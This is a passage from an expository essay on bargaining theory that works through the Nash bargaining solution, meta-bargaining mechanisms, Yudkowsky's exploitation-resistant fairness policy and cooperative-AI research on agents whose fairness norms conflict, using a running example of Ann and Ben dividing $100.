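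Symmetry matters even more here, because the game has many equilibria without it. Suppose players may also propose weighted Nash solutions, and Ann proposes one that gives her a weight of 2/3, so she demands $80. If Ben proposes the symmetric version, he demands $33.33. Both solutions satisfy IIA, so removing the larger claims changes neither demand, and the players repeat them forever. If deadlock leaves them with nothing, Ben would do better to propose Ann's weight and take $20. Once both propose that weight, neither can gain by switching, for the same reason as before. The same is true of every weight between 0 and 1, so the game has as many equilibria as Nash's game of simultaneous demands. With dictatorial solutions, Ann and Ben would each demand the whole $100, and the procedure would have nothing to remove.

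Van Damme's theorem is therefore a reason to prefer Nash's solution to some other symmetric solutions, but it gives no reason to prefer equal weights to unequal ones, because the players can't propose unequal weights.

Trockel (2002) designed a different game, for any number of players, in which players may propose any solution and the outcome is still Nash's. The equal weights must therefore come from the rules of the game, not from limits on what players may propose. Other rules can produce a different solution. For example, *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a procedure by Chun so that only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every problem. If Ann and Ben could also choose the procedure, they would have the same disagreement over which one to use.

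### Dividing everything can reward extreme claims

Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, avoid waste by raising the disagreement point in steps until it reaches an efficient agreement. Suppose each step guarantees each player the smaller of the two amounts that the proposed solutions would give that player. The first step then guarantees Ann $61.80 and Ben $25. If they apply their preferred solutions to the remaining $13.20, Ann's gives her $68.75 in total and Ben's gives her $68.58, a difference of 17 cents.

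This seems an excellent way to settle an honest disagreement, but it is easy to abuse. If Ann proposes her dictatorial solution instead, while Ben still proposes a moderate one, Ben's guarantee is zero. Ann's is $61.80 after one step, $85.41 after two and $94.43 after three, and it keeps rising towards $100.

### Accepting less, but not on terms that reward the other side

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky deals with this problem by giving up efficiency. In the LessWrong post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he suggests accepting less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would under the split you consider fair. The other side then can't profit by claiming to have a different idea of fairness, and you may still reach a deal.

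Suppose Ann sincerely thinks a fair split gives her $75 and Ben $25, while Ben sincerely thinks a fair split gives Ann $61.80 and him $38.20. For each dollar Ann falls short of $75, she insists that Ben fall 10 cents short of $25. For each dollar Ben falls short of $38.20, he insists that Ann fall 10 cents short of $61.80. The best deal that meets both conditions gives Ann $60.33 and Ben $23.53.

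If Ben had exaggerated and called $50 each fair, Ann would have received $47.22 and Ben $22.22. Exaggerating would have cost him $1.31, which gives him a reason not to do it, but it would have cost Ann ten times as much.

This protection costs about $16 in the honest case, which neither player receives. Each would do slightly better by giving in. Ben would get $25 under Ann's split, and Ann would get $61.80 under Ben's. The policy makes sense only if giving in would teach this opponent, or future ones, to make larger claims.

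In reply to the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers fair, here $61.80 for Ann and $25 for Ben. This wastes less ($13.20), but if Ben claims that $90 is his fair share, he still gets $25 while Ann gets only $10. Another reader objected that a spiteful opponent could hurt you without losing any money. Yudkowsky's penalty prevents this. It can be much smaller than 10 cents on the dollar, but a smaller penalty deters less.

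Both versions require people to leave some of the money undivided. Once Ann and Ben have settled, they would both like to divide the remaining $16, and if Ben expects that, he may lose nothing by exaggerating. Yudkowsky assumes players who can inspect each other's decision procedures and so make binding agreements. People usually can't do this, and the students who bargained over discs almost never left one unclaimed. Yudkowsky also warns that the penalty has to be set with the other side's alternatives in mind. It won't deter Ben if he can make up his loss by making the same deal with somebody else.

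Yudkowsky assumes that each side already has its own answer to which split is fair, and his proposal covers only what to do when those answers differ.

### AI agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study what can happen when different owners train agents separately and the agents' ideas of fairness conflict. In their simplest example, two agents each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Both choosing B gives the largest total, both choosing S gives equal payoffs, and a shared coin toss between those two outcomes maximizes the Nash product. Each solution follows a defensible principle, but an agent that follows one principle can end up with nothing when it meets an agent that follows another.

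Impartiality rules out some claims. If the possible outcomes are (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard favours (1, 11), because even with its payoffs swapped to (11, 1), it is worse for both players than (15, 10). But in the B and S game, several answers are compatible with impartiality.

Stastny and colleagues also trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where full cooperation benefits one player more than the other. A pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible by at least one of the norms in the experiment, and 0 if cooperation fails completely. Two agents that maximized total reward scored 0.82. When one maximized total reward and the other also aimed to reduce inequality, the pair scored 0.12 with the norms assigned one way and 0.92 with them reversed. Presumably the score was low because the player who gains less took extra coins to reduce inequality, and the other punished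 this as cheating. With the norms reversed, neither player takes more than the other expects. So different norms do little harm unless the players' claims are incompatible, just as Ann and Ben would have no dispute if each preferred the rule that favours the other.

Agents that could switch norms did better. Making one agent in the worst pairing flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But a flexible agent that meets a rigid one ends up following the rigid agent's norm. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between cooperating reliably and avoiding exploitation. Ann faces the same tradeoff when Ben won't change his position.

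Later work looks for improvements that don't require agreement about fairness. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that read each other's code and renegotiate if their original choices would lead to an inefficient result. In the paper's example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting. One slot is worth 3 and 1 to the people they represent, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If both assistants insist on their own side's favourite, there is no meeting, but renegotiation can move them to the third slot.

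DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this guarantees each side 1 instead of 0, but it guarantees Ann and Ben nothing, because giving the whole $100 to either of them is efficient.

Programs also have to avoid committing too soon. DiGiovanni (2026), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before learning that the other has done the same. DiGiovanni acknowledges that such commitments could prevent agents from adopting the improvements the agenda recommends. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents based on language models could instead make commitments to each other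 about values, but leaves this idea for future research to test.

### Settling the rule before the stakes are known

It is much easier to agree on a rule before anyone knows whom it will favour. Two people starting a business can agree to split profits in proportion to investment before either knows who will have more to invest. The amounts they invest then determine their weights. If they wait until they have invested, each can work out how much every rule would pay them, and it becomes hard to tell whether they favour a rule because it is fair or because it pays them more.

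The two sides may find it easier to agree on the reason for a weight than on a number. If they do agree on the reason, they should also settle who will measure the relevant fact and which solution the weight belongs to, since the same weight can lead to very different splits under different solutions. If they agree only to "take contributions into account", they leave nearly the whole dispute unresolved.

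Sometimes there is no such moment of ignorance. Ann already knows that she is less risk averse than Ben and probably still will be next year, so she can predict which rules will favour her before she knows how much money is at stake. A large company dealing with a small one can make the same prediction. In other cases the dispute has already begun, or the parties never meet beforehand, as with AI agents whose owners train them separately. An early agreement is also of little use if the side that comes to regret it can reopen the talks.

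If Ann and Ben can't agree on a rule in advance, they can ask someone with no stake in the result to choose one. They could also each commit to a rule that passes the swap test, pay out the $61.80 and $25 that both rules allow, and argue only about the remaining $13.20. If the talks then fail, they lose that amount instead of the full $100.
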